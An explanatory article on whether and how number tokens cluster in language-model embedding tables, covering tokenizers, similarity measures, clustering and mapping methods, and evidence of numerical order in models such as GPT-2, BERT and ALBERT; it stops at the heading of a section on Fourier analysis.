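# Clustering of number tokens in language model embeddings

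## How language models turn numbers into vectors

A language model predicts pieces of text, called tokens, from the text before or around them. It computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so it first converts each token into a vector whose values it learned in training. Some tokens are numbers written in digits, such as "7", "42" or "1998". In many models, the vectors for these tokens cluster, meaning that they lie closer to one another than to the vectors for words or punctuation. Researchers have asked how much this clustering reflects what numbers mean rather than only where they appear in text.

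### Tokens and tokenizers

A tokenizer is a fixed procedure that splits text into pieces called tokens, and its vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can produce. Meister (2026) notes in *TokEval* that a vocabulary could consist of bytes or single characters, but sequences would then be much longer and require more computation. Nearly all current models instead use subwords, which range from a single character to a full word.

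The most common way to build such a vocabulary is byte pair encoding, which Singh and Strouse (2024) describe in *Tokenization counts*. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the two entries that appear side by side most often in a large sample of text, and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new entry. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size chosen in advance. Because the procedure chooses pairs only by frequency, it is haphazard which numbers get their own token. Singh and Strouse found that in the GPT-3 tokenizer, a number such as 710 may have its own token while 711 does not.

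The tokens are defined before the model exists, and one task of training is to find coordinates for each of them, as Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) explain in *The structure of the token space for large language models*.

### A table of vectors

Those coordinates sit in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. To process "42", the model looks up that token's row, which is its input embedding. BERT, a Google model from 2018, has about 30,000 rows of 768 numbers each. According to Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the largest Llama 3 model has 128,000 tokens and vectors of length 16,384. Its table therefore has about 2.1 billion entries. In a small model, the table can hold most of the parameters. *Gemma 3 270M's Digit Embeddings*, a blog post on one of Google's smallest models, reports that the table holds 170 million of the model's 270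 million parameters.

The input embedding of "42" is the same in a recipe, a football score and a line of code. Later layers mix in the surrounding text and produce vectors called hidden states. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* that each model has exactly one input vector for the token 42, so tests of these vectors can't average over many examples of the same token.

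The standard measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1. The score is 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles. Two random vectors with 768 entries typically score within a few hundredths of 0, so a similarity of 0.3 between two tokens is very unlikely to be due to chance.

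People can't visualise 768 dimensions, so researchers draw two-dimensional maps. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a cloud of points spreads out most, then the direction at right angles to it that has most of the remaining spread, and so on. Keeping the first two directions gives a flat picture. The same method can reduce two dimensions to one. For example, the points (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4) spread mainly along the diagonal that rises to the right, which carries 90% of their variance. Measured along this diagonal from the centre of the cloud, they sit at −2.1, 0, 0 and 2.1. The single coordinate keeps most of the variance, but (2, 3) and (3, 2) now share the same position even though they were 1.4 apart. Similarly, points that look close together on a PCA map of a whole vocabulary may be far apart in the original space.

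### The output matrix, and tying

To predict the next token, a model uses an output matrix, which, like the embedding table, holds one vector per token. The model takes the dot product of its last hidden state with each vector, and the larger the product, the higher the probability it assigns to that token. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended using the same table for input and output, a practice known as tying. Tying saves parameters, and in their experiments it also improved predictions.

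GPT-2, BERT and Gemma tie their input and output embedding tables, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and the larger Qwen3 models keep them separate, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026). Models in the same family can differ, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 among the smaller models that tie their tables.

Whether a model's input and output vectors are tied affects what a map of its embeddings shows. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B after fitting the best linear transformation between their tables. The tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output vectors, but only 0.53 with its input vectors. The two versions were trained on somewhat different data, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering. Clusters of number tokens in GPT-2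 therefore probably reflect how the model predicts numbers more than how it processes them as input.

### Which numbers have a vector

A number has a row in the table only if the tokenizer has a token for it, and here models differ widely.

BERT's vocabulary includes number strings based on how frequently they occur. *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings*, a blog post that maps the whole embedding table, reports tokens for all 10 one-digit and all 100 two-digit strings, but for only 258 three-digit and 304 four-digit strings. Most of the four-digit strings are years from the past five centuries. The two-digit strings include those with leading zeros, such as "07", which has a separate embedding from "7". In ModernBERT, a later related model, Rami found 877 three-digit and 197 four-digit tokens, along with unusual ones such as "12345" and "99999999" (*ModernBERT's context-free embeddings*).

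GPT-2's set of number tokens is also irregular. Every integer up to 521 has its own token. Above that there are gaps, though the years from 1930 to 2020 all have tokens. In total, 916 of the first 10,000 integers have their own token. Robinson and colleagues count 1,694 number tokens among GPT-2's 50,257 because they include any token that contains a digit. By the same rule, Mistral 7B has only 31.

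Later developers chose deliberately how to split numbers. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has an entry for every string of one, two or three digits. According to *SuperBPE* (2025), GPT-3.5 started this convention, and Llama 3 and OLMo 2 adopted it. Llama 3 therefore has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, which is why Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, and many others work with that range. Gemma instead has tokens only for the ten single digits. Both conventions are still in use. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) records single digits for Qwen3.8 and groups of up to three for MiniMax-M3.1. Anthropic's models appear to use groups of up to three as well, since token counts from September 2026 in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) fit groups of three digits from the left in two Claude models.

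The number 1998 shows what this means in practice.

| Tokenizer | Pieces of "1998" | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, GPT-2 | 1998 | 1 |
| Llama 3 | 199, 8 | 2 |
| SuperBPE | 1, 998 | 2 |
| Gemma | 1, 9, 9, 8 | 4 |
| Mistral | a space, then 1, 9, 9, 8 | 5 |

Llama 3 splits numbers starting from the left, while SuperBPE starts from the right. *IGC* (2025) confirmed the Llama 3 direction by inspecting the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The extra token in Mistral is a leading space, which *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) also reports for Phi.

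One can ask whether "1998" lies near "1999" in the input embeddings of BERT or GPT-2, but not in those of Llama 3 or Gemma, which have no vector for either year. Llama 3 does have a vector for "199", but it uses the same vector for the integer 199, for the start of every year in the 1990s, and for the start of longer numbers written without commas, such as 199000. Gemma has number vectors only for the ten digits, so only those can cluster, and anything the model represents about 1998 as a quantity has to arise in its hidden states. The choice of tokenizer also affects which structure a model learns.

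### Where any resemblance comes from

A language model looks up each token's vector by row number, not by spelling. The tokens "42" and "43" share a digit and differ by one, but their rows start out as unrelated random values with a cosine similarity near 0. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) shows this starting point directly in models trained on number sequences instead of text. On a PCA map, the randomly initialised tokens had no structure at first and formed an organised pattern during training.

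In text, the pattern has to come from context. Whenever "42" occurs in a training passage, training adjusts its input vector in the direction that would have improved the predictions there. "She is 42 years old" and "she is 43 years old" are likely to be followed by similar text, so the two vectors receive similar adjustments. The output matrix changes in a similar way. Each training step moves the vector of the token that came next towards the current hidden state, and moves the vectors of tokens to which the model gave too much probability away from it, so numbers that follow similar phrases tend to move in similar directions.

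Training can move the vectors only a little from their random starting values. Lopardo and colleagues found that after 20,000 training steps, the input vectors of the untied OLMo-1B still had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with their starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output vectors. A good part of each input vector was therefore still noise at that point.

FastText, an older method for making word vectors, is an exception. In *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) built each word's vector by adding up vectors for its character pieces. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of "where", whose pieces are "<wh", "whe", "her", "ere" and "re>", with angle brackets marking the ends of the word, plus longer pieces of up to six characters and the whole word. Split the same way, "1998" and "1999" have ten pieces each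 and share three of them, "<19", "199" and "<199", so their vectors would have a similarity of roughly 0.3 before any training. "42" and "43" are too short to share any pieces. Spelling may therefore explain some of the structure among FastText's longer numbers, but this explanation doesn't apply to BERT or Llama.

### Three claims and two explanations

People who write that a model's number vectors are "structured" can mean quite different things by it.

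The weakest claim, category clustering, is that number tokens lie nearer to one another than to other kinds of token. *Aligned at the Start* (2024), for instance, reports that numbers and symbols are separate from the rest of the vocabulary. The claim would hold even if the number tokens were in no particular order within their cluster, with "7" beside "1850" and far from "8".

Value order is a claim about the inside of the clump. It holds if the neighbours of "42" are "41" and "43".

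Another claim is that a number's arithmetic properties, such as whether it is even or what its last digit is, can be recovered from its vector. The usual test is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained on some of the vectors and tested on the rest. Vectors can be ordered by value and still fail this test. If the vectors for 0 to 999 lay in order along a straight line, a linear probe could only divide the line into stretches. Any long stretch would contain all ten last digits in roughly equal shares, so the probe would do barely better than guessing. Conversely, if the vectors formed ten tight groups by last digit, with "7", "17" and "27" in the same group, the last digit would be easy to predict, but "27" would not be especially close to "28".

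There are two competing explanations for any structure found in number vectors. The first is that the model has learned to represent quantity, or the workings of the decimal system, because doing so helps it predict text in which people count, give dates and calculate. The second is that the structure is a by-product of text statistics, meaning how often each number occurs and what text surrounds it. Fu and colleagues found support for the second explanation by counting how often each number from 0 to 999 appears in a body of web text. The counts alone rise and fall with periods of 2, 5 and 10, the same periods that other researchers had found in number vectors and attributed to learned arithmetic.

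Numerical value and co-occurrence statistics are compatible explanations for value order in number embeddings, because how often numbers appear together in text depends partly on their values. For example, people mention 1998 and 1999 together because the two years are adjacent. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) makes this point precisely for months and historical years. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them, and the paper proves that this regularity is enough to arrange the months in a circle in simple word-vector models. A model that learned only which number tokens appear together could learn their order in the same way.

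The explanations do differ in other cases. Some patterns in text have little to do with quantity. For example, "747" appears near mentions of aircraft, and round numbers are common because people round. A model's number vectors may also be in perfect numerical order without the model ever using that order to calculate, and inspecting the vectors alone can't show whether it does.

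## Maps of the whole vocabulary: whether number tokens form a region of their own

Category clustering concerns where number tokens lie relative to the rest of the vocabulary, so a test of it must also include words, word fragments and punctuation. Researchers have used several measures that differ in what counts as a cluster, and some yield clusters in almost any data.

### Neighbours and distances

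The most direct test takes one number token, ranks all other tokens by their similarity to it, and counts the number tokens among the top ten. The count means little without a baseline, because a large category fills some of the places by chance. In GPT-2, 1,694 of the 50,257 tokens contain a digit:

1,694 / 50,257 ≈ 0.034

If a token's position were unrelated to its category, about 3.4% of its neighbours, or roughly one in 30, would contain a digit. A number token with nine such neighbours out of ten would have 27 times the proportion expected by chance.

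The size of the category also limits how many of a token's nearest neighbours can contain a digit. Only 31 of Mistral 7B's 32,016 tokens contain one, so the chance rate is 0.1%. Even if the other 30 were the closest neighbours of a token with a digit, they would make up only 30% of its nearest hundred.

The silhouette score uses distances instead of ranks. For one token, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its score is

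s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A silhouette score near 1 means the token is deep inside its group, 0 means it is on the border, and a negative score means it is closer to the other group. Suppose "42" has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to every other number token and 0.1 to every word in the nearest group. If all the vectors have length 1, the distances are 1.18 and 1.34, and the score is 0.16 / 1.34, or 0.12. The usual rules of thumb would class that as a poor cluster, although a similarity of 0.3 is far above chance. Even real groups in embedding tables get low silhouette scores, because nearly all the distances are large and similar.

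The score also depends on the choice of comparison group. It will look better if b is the distance to the rest of the vocabulary taken together than if b is the distance to a nearby group such as the names of the months.

*Aligned at the Start* rejects measures of this kind. It argues that compactness and separation are poor guides to whether a group is real, because embedding space isn't Euclidean and concepts have vague borders. The point about vague borders is reasonable, but the objection about Euclidean space is in some tension with the paper's own method, which also starts from distances between the same vectors.

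### Dividing the table with k-means

Both measures above require deciding in advance which tokens are numbers. Clustering algorithms divide up the embedding table without labels, and the researcher then checks whether any of the groups consists of numbers.

The most common clustering algorithm, k-means, starts with k points as provisional centres. It assigns every token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. For example, with values 1, 2, 9 and 10 and starting centres at 1 and 2, the first round groups 9 and 10 with 2, and the centres move to 1 and 7. Now 2 is closer to the first centre, so it switches, the centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and the algorithm stops with 1 and 2 in one group and 9 and 10 in the other. Because k-means always returns k clusters, even when the values are evenly spaced, any evidence that number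 tokens form their own region has to come from which tokens the clusters contain.

Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, used k-means to group the input embeddings of RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT with 50,265 tokens, into 200 clusters. After reading through the clusters by hand, they set aside 74 as uninteresting, most of them made up entirely of special symbols and word parts, and listed 67 whose members were clearly related in meaning. One of the 67 consists of years, with 1978, 1970, 1977, 1969 and 1980 closest to its centre. The list has no cluster of ordinary integers, but it includes only the clearer examples, so RoBERTa may still group them together.

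Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, also clustered tokens, using the output matrix of OLMoE. This model sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks, known as experts. To find out how narrowly each expert specialises, they used the vocabulary clusters as a list of topics, with k ranging from 10 to 5,000. At k = 50, one of their example clusters holds three-digit numbers, including 199, 128, 125, 255, 999 and 509.

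With about 50,000 tokens and 50 clusters, an average cluster has about 1,000 members. To form a group at that coarse setting, three-digit numbers must differ from the rest of the vocabulary about as much as its other broad divisions differ from one another. Still, the evidence is a handful of members from a single example cluster. Herbst and colleagues had no reason to count how many of OLMoE's number tokens fell outside it, which is the figure needed here. The result also concerns output vectors, not input embeddings.

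### Communities in a neighbour graph

*Aligned at the Start*, by Khatir, Kabra and Reddy, has the most detailed account of where numbers sit in a whole vocabulary. The authors turned the embedding table into a graph, in which each token has links to its k nearest neighbours by cosine distance (this k is a number of neighbours, and has nothing to do with the k of k-means). A link of length d has the weight

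w = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ)

where ρ is the distance from the token to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets a weight of 1, whether it is close by or far away. The authors choose σ separately for each token so that its k weights add up to log₂ k. Tokens in crowded and in empty parts of the space end up with the same total weight, which stops dense regions from dominating the result. The price is that a group in the graph needn't be tight in absolute terms. Its members only have to be closer to one another than to anything else.

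The next step looks for communities, sets of tokens with more links among themselves than chance would produce. The measure of this surplus is modularity:

Q = (1/2m) Σ [A_ij − s_i s_j / 2m]

The sum runs over all pairs of tokens in the same community. A_ij is the weight of the link between tokens i and j, s_i is the total weight of the links at token i, and m is the total weight in the graph. The second term is the expected weight between i and j if the links were placed at random.

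In an example with six tokens, "7", "8" and "9" are all linked to one another, as are "red", "green" and "blue", and one more link joins "9" to "red". All seven links have weight 1. The number community contains three of the seven links, or 0.43. Its tokens have half of all the link ends, so random linking would put 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the links inside it. The surplus is 0.18. The colour community has the same surplus, and Q is the sum of the two, 0.36. Putting all six tokens into one community would give a Q of 0.

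The Louvain method searches for a division with high modularity. Each token starts as its own community and moves into whichever neighbouring community raises modularity most, until no move helps. The method then shrinks every community to a single point and starts again. Khatir and colleagues allowed only one or two rounds of this merging, because they found that repeated merging departs from the original distances. To get coarser and finer groups, they instead lowered k in steps from 100 to 6 and split each community again at every step. The 30,000 tokens of ALBERT, a lighter version of BERT, formed 8 communities at k = 100, 1,058 at k = 50 and 8,626 at k = 6.

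Even at the coarsest setting, ALBERT's communities included one for names of people and places, one for adverbs, one for word fragments and one for some of the number symbols. Numbers and symbols, which the authors found to be separate from all other tokens, divide further into these kinds:

- years
- integers
- amounts of money, such as "$1"
- ratios and times, such as "2:1" and "3:30"
- fractions, such as "/8"
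- large values, such as "100,000"
- percentages, such as "42%"

The integers then split roughly by hundreds. One community covers 0 to 100, another 300 to 400, and a third everything from 400 up, but the numbers between 100 and 300 divide at 262 instead of 200. The community of years runs from 1816 to 2021 and has 203 members. Khatir and colleagues also scored how well each community keeps its numbers in order by value.

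Such a fine division is possible only because ALBERT's tokenizer keeps "$1" and "42%" as single tokens. These vectors aren't computed from spelling, so the model must have learned from usage to put "42%" near other percentages and away from "42".

The authors ran the same procedure on three other sets of vectors: T5, a Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another; GloVe, a 2014 set of word vectors built from co-occurrence counts; and Llama 3. They found communities in all three but judged those in GloVe to be less clean. The figures for these models concern names and places. The detailed results for numbers come from ALBERT alone, and they rest on the authors' description and on cluster labels that GPT-4 suggested and a person corrected. The evidence for names is firmer because the authors could check them against outside databases. In ALBERT's largest community of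 female names, 87% of the 552 tokens were correct.

Some indirect evidence suggests that other models would give similar results. Khatir and colleagues took the tokens that two models share and compared each token's ten nearest neighbours in both. The 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and T5 shared 58% of these neighbours on average, and the largest ALBERT model shared 49% with the same Llama model. Unrelated embeddings would share almost none. But these are averages over about 20,000 tokens, and only a small part of those are numbers.

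Like k-means, Louvain divides data even when it has no real clusters, and it finds communities with positive modularity even in random graphs. The result on ALBERT is still hard to dismiss, because a random division of 30,000 tokens would not put two centuries of years in the same community.

### Local dimension

In their 2024 study of GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral, Robinson and colleagues measured how the surroundings of number tokens differ from those of other tokens, rather than looking for groups.

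Their measure is local dimension. Draw a sphere around a token and count the tokens inside, then enlarge the sphere and count again. On a flat sheet of evenly spread points, doubling the radius takes in four times as many points, and in a solid block it takes in eight times as many. In general the count grows as the radius to the power n, where n is the dimension, so

n = log(N₂ / N₁) / log(r₂ / r₁)

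If doubling the radius takes in eight times as many tokens, n = log 8 / log 2 = 3. For each token, Robinson and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithms of count and radius and took its slope as the dimension. Their results for tokens with and without a digit were as follows:

| Model | Tokens with a digit | Median dimension, with a digit | Median dimension, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,694 | 15.8 | 498 |
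| Llemma 7B | 44 | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

In GPT-2, the middle half of the number tokens have dimensions between 10.7 and 22.1, compared with 384 to 566 for the middle half of the other tokens. At the other tokens' median dimension of 498, increasing a sphere's radius by 1% takes in about 140 times as many tokens. A typical word or fragment therefore has almost nothing near it, and then a large part of the vocabulary at nearly the same distance, much as it would in a cloud of random vectors. At the number tokens' median of 15.8, the same increase takes in only 17% more tokens, so some tokens are clearly near a number token and others are clearly further away.

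This shows that number tokens in GPT-2 have unusual surroundings, but not that their neighbours are other numbers, because the count includes tokens of every kind. For evidence that numbers lie near each other, Robinson and colleagues rely on a two-dimensional map, in which most number tokens fall in one region. The region also contains some other tokens, and a few numbers lie outside it.

GPT-2's non-number tokens fall into two groups, and the smaller group also has low dimension. It consists largely of tokens related to dates and current events, and its tokens are mostly whole words. Word fragments become more common as the dimension rises, so part of the gap between 15.8 and 498 may reflect the difference between complete expressions and fragments.

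The estimated dimension also depends on the scale of measurement. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) estimated two dimensions for each token, one from smaller spheres and one from larger ones. Over all of GPT-2's tokens, the median was 389 at the smaller scale and 14 at the larger. Since 97% of those tokens contain no digit, a typical word has about the same dimension at the larger scale as the number tokens had in the earlier study. The 2025 paper gives no separate figures for numbers, so it doesn't show whether numbers and words would still differ if both were measured at the same scale.

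The 2025 paper mainly tested whether the space around each token is smooth, an assumption of many theories of these models. In GPT-2, the test rejected smoothness at 68 tokens, none of which contains a digit. This is only weak evidence that the number region is especially regular, because at the chance rate of 3.4%, about two of the 68 would be number tokens, and about one time in ten none would be. In Pythia, another open model, the rejected tokens include "1990", "198" and "120".

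### Why Llemma and Mistral look different

Robinson and colleagues found that nearly half of the number tokens in Llemma, an open model for mathematics, and in Mistral had a local dimension of zero. They take this to mean that these tokens are isolated from all other tokens, which is the opposite of clustering. A later paper, *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025), counted tokens as isolated if their dimension was below 1.

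The 2024 study draws a bold conclusion from this contrast, that GPT-2 is bad at arithmetic because its number tokens lie close together. A language model's layers are continuous functions, which map nearby points to nearby points, so the study argues that GPT-2 will tend to treat these tokens as interchangeable. Llemma and Mistral, whose number tokens are farther apart, do better at arithmetic.

The argument is weak. A continuous function can magnify a small difference by any amount, and a network with many layers can move two close vectors far apart. The models also differ in many ways besides the layout of their number tokens. Llemma and Mistral have 7 billion parameters, dozens of times as many as a GPT-2 with vectors of length 768, and Llemma was trained on mathematics.

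GPT-2 and Mistral also have different tokenizers, and what counts as a number token differs between them. Many of GPT-2's number tokens are integers and years that appear in similar sentences. In Mistral, at most ten of the 31 number tokens are the ordinary digits, and each digit appears in prices, dates and telephone numbers.

Samples this small can't support much, and Robinson and colleagues warn readers about sampling error. Their method also leaves out each token's nearest neighbours. In Llemma, roughly the nearest hundred tokens were all at the same distance from the tokens they examined, possibly because of rounding, and in Mistral roughly the nearest 150, so they began their estimates beyond these. The smallest sphere they used therefore held more tokens than there are number tokens in the whole vocabulary. If the ten digits were one another's closest neighbours in Mistral, this estimate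 couldn't detect it. The counts of number tokens are also puzzling, because the paper describes the two models as having the same set of tokens but finds 44 with a digit in one and 31 in the other.

A token's isolation in the embedding table does seem related to how a model behaves. Robinson, Dey and Kushner gave Llemma each token as a prompt and built a new vector for it from the probabilities in the model's responses. Tokens that were isolated in the embedding table had lower dimensions in this reconstruction as well. This finding is about isolated tokens in general, not number tokens in particular.

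### What t-SNE and UMAP do to clusters

The most vivid evidence that numbers form a region of their own comes from pictures, mostly made with t-SNE or UMAP. These methods build a new layout designed to keep each point's neighbours beside it, whereas PCA shows the cloud of points from a fixed angle.

t-SNE gives every token a set of weights over the others, high for its nearest neighbours and almost zero for the rest. It adjusts the reach of these weights for each token, so that tokens in crowded and in empty regions have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the points around the page until the weights computed from the page resemble the original ones. UMAP begins with the weighted graph that Khatir and colleagues borrowed from it, then pulls linked tokens together and pushes the others apart.

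Neither method preserves the width of the gaps between clusters. In the silhouette example above, number tokens were 1.18 apart and 1.34 from the nearest words. A t-SNE map could show that modest difference as two clusters with a wide gap between them.

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proves that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters when the data contain them. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that a t-SNE map can also badly misrepresent the data. In one of its examples, all the points are at nearly the same distance from one another, but the map shows two conspicuous clusters. In another, the data form two clusters apart from a single badly placed point, but the map shows a shapeless blob. The first example is more worrying here, because most of GPT-2's tokens are at nearly equal distances from one another. Robinson and colleagues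 (2024) used t-SNE for their map of GPT-2, and they note that the method can create spurious components.

*Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* shows the same embedding table under PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, so the three maps can be compared. The post began with a question at a seminar about a PCA map of BERT's vocabulary, which looked like Pac-Man with a tuft of hair. Colouring in the tokens showed that the tuft was made up of numbers.

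This tuft in the PCA map is better evidence of a separate region than the tidier clusters in the other two maps. PCA is a projection, which can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so tokens that stand apart in the map are at least that far apart in the full space. PCA also did not use any information about which tokens were numbers, since the author added the colours afterwards.

The t-SNE and UMAP maps show more detail, but that detail is less certain. In both, the years form a long curve, with "70s", "80s" and "90s" beside the years they refer to. In the UMAP map, the one- and two-digit numbers form their own group, and the three-digit numbers split into two parts, roughly by whether they begin with a 1. Round numbers such as 1000, 1500 and 5000 lie near the three-digit numbers instead of with the years. PCA shows the years as a much more scattered line, so the curve is probably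 narrow partly because of t-SNE and UMAP themselves.

The t-SNE map also places the various kinds of number closer together than the UMAP map does, but the author advises against reading much into that. The post gives the example of two linked rings in three dimensions. t-SNE and UMAP both draw the rings as separate objects, while PCA keeps the link visible.

The k-means and graph studies avoid this problem because they looked for groups in the full space. Khatir and colleagues chose the full space for this reason and used UMAP only to draw the results.

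### Frequency and other tight categories

The clustering of number tokens is only interesting if they cluster more than comparable tokens, which would have to be about as common in text. None of the studies above controls for frequency.

Token frequency probably affects how tightly a group of tokens appears to cluster. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou, 2025) followed the embeddings of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B through training. The vectors of frequent words settled early, while those of rarer words kept some of their random starting values. This leftover randomness makes vectors look unrelated, so a group of common tokens will seem tighter than a group of rare ones, even if the tokens in each group are equally similar in use. BERT's tokens for one- and two-digit numbers are more common than many of the fragments around them.

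A fair test would pair every number token with a random word of the same frequency and measure clustering in both sets the same way. Frequency alone should account for any clustering among the words, so any extra clustering among the numbers would be due to their being numbers.

Numbers look fairly ordinary when compared with other categories that form tight clusters. In RoBERTa's embeddings, Grindrod and Grindrod found a cluster of years, along with equally clear clusters of first names, surnames, countries, cities, time zones and body parts. Typography can also split a category. First names form two clusters, with "John" and "Michael" near the centre of both, because RoBERTa has different tokens for a name with and without a space before it.

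*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives a rare numerical comparison, though it groups a model's experts by the words they promote, not the tokens themselves. Experts that promote modern years had a coherence score of 0.57, compared with 0.48 for verbs of creation and 0.36 for auxiliary verbs. Experts that promote small integers scored 0.47, no higher than those for verbs of creation. None of these maps reports a comparison for months, although months are a closed and regular set.

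A model can give a category its own region without representing anything like quantity, as it does for surnames. The borders of the number region also seem to depend more on how tokens are used than on their values. In BERT, number words such as "five" form a separate group from digits such as "5", even though they denote the same quantities, and Roman numerals form another group. "Million" and "billion" lie closer to adjectives than to other numbers. In ALBERT, "42%" is grouped with other percentages and "42" with the integers.

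## Order and periodicity among the number tokens

ALBERT's integer tokens fall into communities by rough size, but this grouping doesn't show how the numbers within each community are arranged. Researchers have used PCA maps and neighbour counts to look for numerical order, and the Fourier transform to look for repeating patterns, such as similarities between numbers with the same last digit.

### A number line in ALBERT

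Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, examined the input embeddings of all eight ALBERT models, which come in four sizes, each at two stages of training. They took the numbers from 0 to 20, both as digits ("7") and as words ("seven"), and used PCA to plot the 42 vectors in two dimensions.

The digits form one long, narrow cluster and the words form another. Values mostly increase along the length of each cluster, in the same direction in both. The step from "3" to "9" therefore points roughly the same way as the step from "three" to "nine", and a single axis across the map would put both sets in approximate order. This alignment must come from similarities in how people use the two forms. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reports a similar near-parallel layout for digits and English number words in Qwen2.5-Math, though in vectors taken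 from sentences.

The order isn't perfect. Zero sits in an odd place in both forms, as does twenty, and the values above ten crowd together.

Wennberg and Henter's map of the numbers from 0 to 100 forms a horseshoe. PCA often produces this shape when each item resembles its neighbours and the resemblance soon fades. If "0" has almost nothing in common with either "50" or "100", it should be about equally far from both. A straight line would put "100" twice as far from "0" as "50" is, but a curve can put them at similar distances. The horseshoe is therefore evidence of order, but it doesn't mean that the model represents quantity as curved.

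A number's position on this map depends on more than its size. Multiples of ten lie closer to the middle, as do 25, 75 and numbers that can be halved many times. The number 100 stands out most.

The words "hundred", "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" give a cleaner test. They appear in the right order along the first principal axis in all eight models. Five words can be arranged in 120 orders, and an axis can be read from either end, so the probability of this happening by chance in one model is 1 in 60. The eight models had similar training, so they aren't eight independent tests, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The words from "first" to "seventh" are also in order in every model, while "eighth", "ninth" and "tenth" are often out of order.

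Wennberg and Henter suggest that the spacing is closer to logarithmic than linear. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the gap between 1 and 2 is about seven times the gap between 10 and 11. The gap between "hundred" and "thousand" should be a third of the gap between "thousand" and "million", and it was the shortest gap in every model. But they also point out that the crowding of large numbers and the odd position of round ones may come from how often each number occurs in text. They judged the order of the digits by eye, so we can't tell from their maps how many numbers are out of place.

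### Scoring the order

*Aligned at the Start* puts a figure on the order, again for ALBERT. A number x passes the test if it is among the k nearest neighbours of both x − 1 and x + 1. For example, "42" passes if both "41" and "43" have it on their lists. The score is the share of a community's numbers that pass:

| Community | Members | k-5 (relaxed) | k-3 | k-1 (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, 1816–2021 | 203 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
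| 0–100 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 100–262 | 115 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 263–300 | 37 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 300–400 | 82 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 400 and above | 110 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The paper gives no chance level, but it is easy to work out. If 100 tokens lay in random positions, "42" would be among the five nearest neighbours of "41" with a probability of 5/99, and likewise for "43". The probability of both is

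(5/99)² ≈ 0.0026

or 0.26%. The actual score of 0.92 is about 360 times as high.

The strict column's label can't be literally correct, though. With k = 1, each token has only one nearest neighbour, and for "42" to pass, it would have to be the nearest neighbour of both "41" and "43". Each passing token must therefore be the nearest neighbour of two others, so at most about half the tokens could pass. But the years score 0.86, and three other communities also exceed 0.5.

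Khatir and colleagues define k only as the number of nearest neighbours, and describe the strict test as one where a number lies exactly between the numbers on either side. They may have allowed one neighbour on each side, two in all. The relaxed test would then allow ten neighbours, and the chance level would rise to (10/99)², or about 1%. A score of 0.92 is still far above that, so the finding of value order doesn't depend on how they counted neighbours.

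A more serious concern is that each score covers only the numbers in its community. The communities came from links between near neighbours, so a number in an unusual position may have ended up in a different community. The community for 100 to 262 has 115 members, but that range contains 163 integers, so its perfect score on the relaxed test does not cover the other 48.

The test also checks only each number's nearest neighbours, so the numbers could lie along a line, a horseshoe or a tangled curve and still score 1, as long as each one stayed close to the next. It does rule out an arrangement dominated by the last digit, because the nearest neighbours of "42" would then be numbers such as "32" and "52", and "42" would fail. In ALBERT, value affects which numbers are closest more than the last digit does.

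The years are in better order than any group of ordinary integers. Text statistics could explain this gap, since neighbouring years such as 1947 and 1948 often appear together in chronologies and date ranges, while numbers such as 347 and 348 rarely do. Rare tokens also keep more of their random starting values, which blurs their order. If the model had simply learned quantity, there would be no obvious reason for the gap, although a model that learned quantity from few examples might show a similar one.

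### How a Fourier transform finds a repeating pattern

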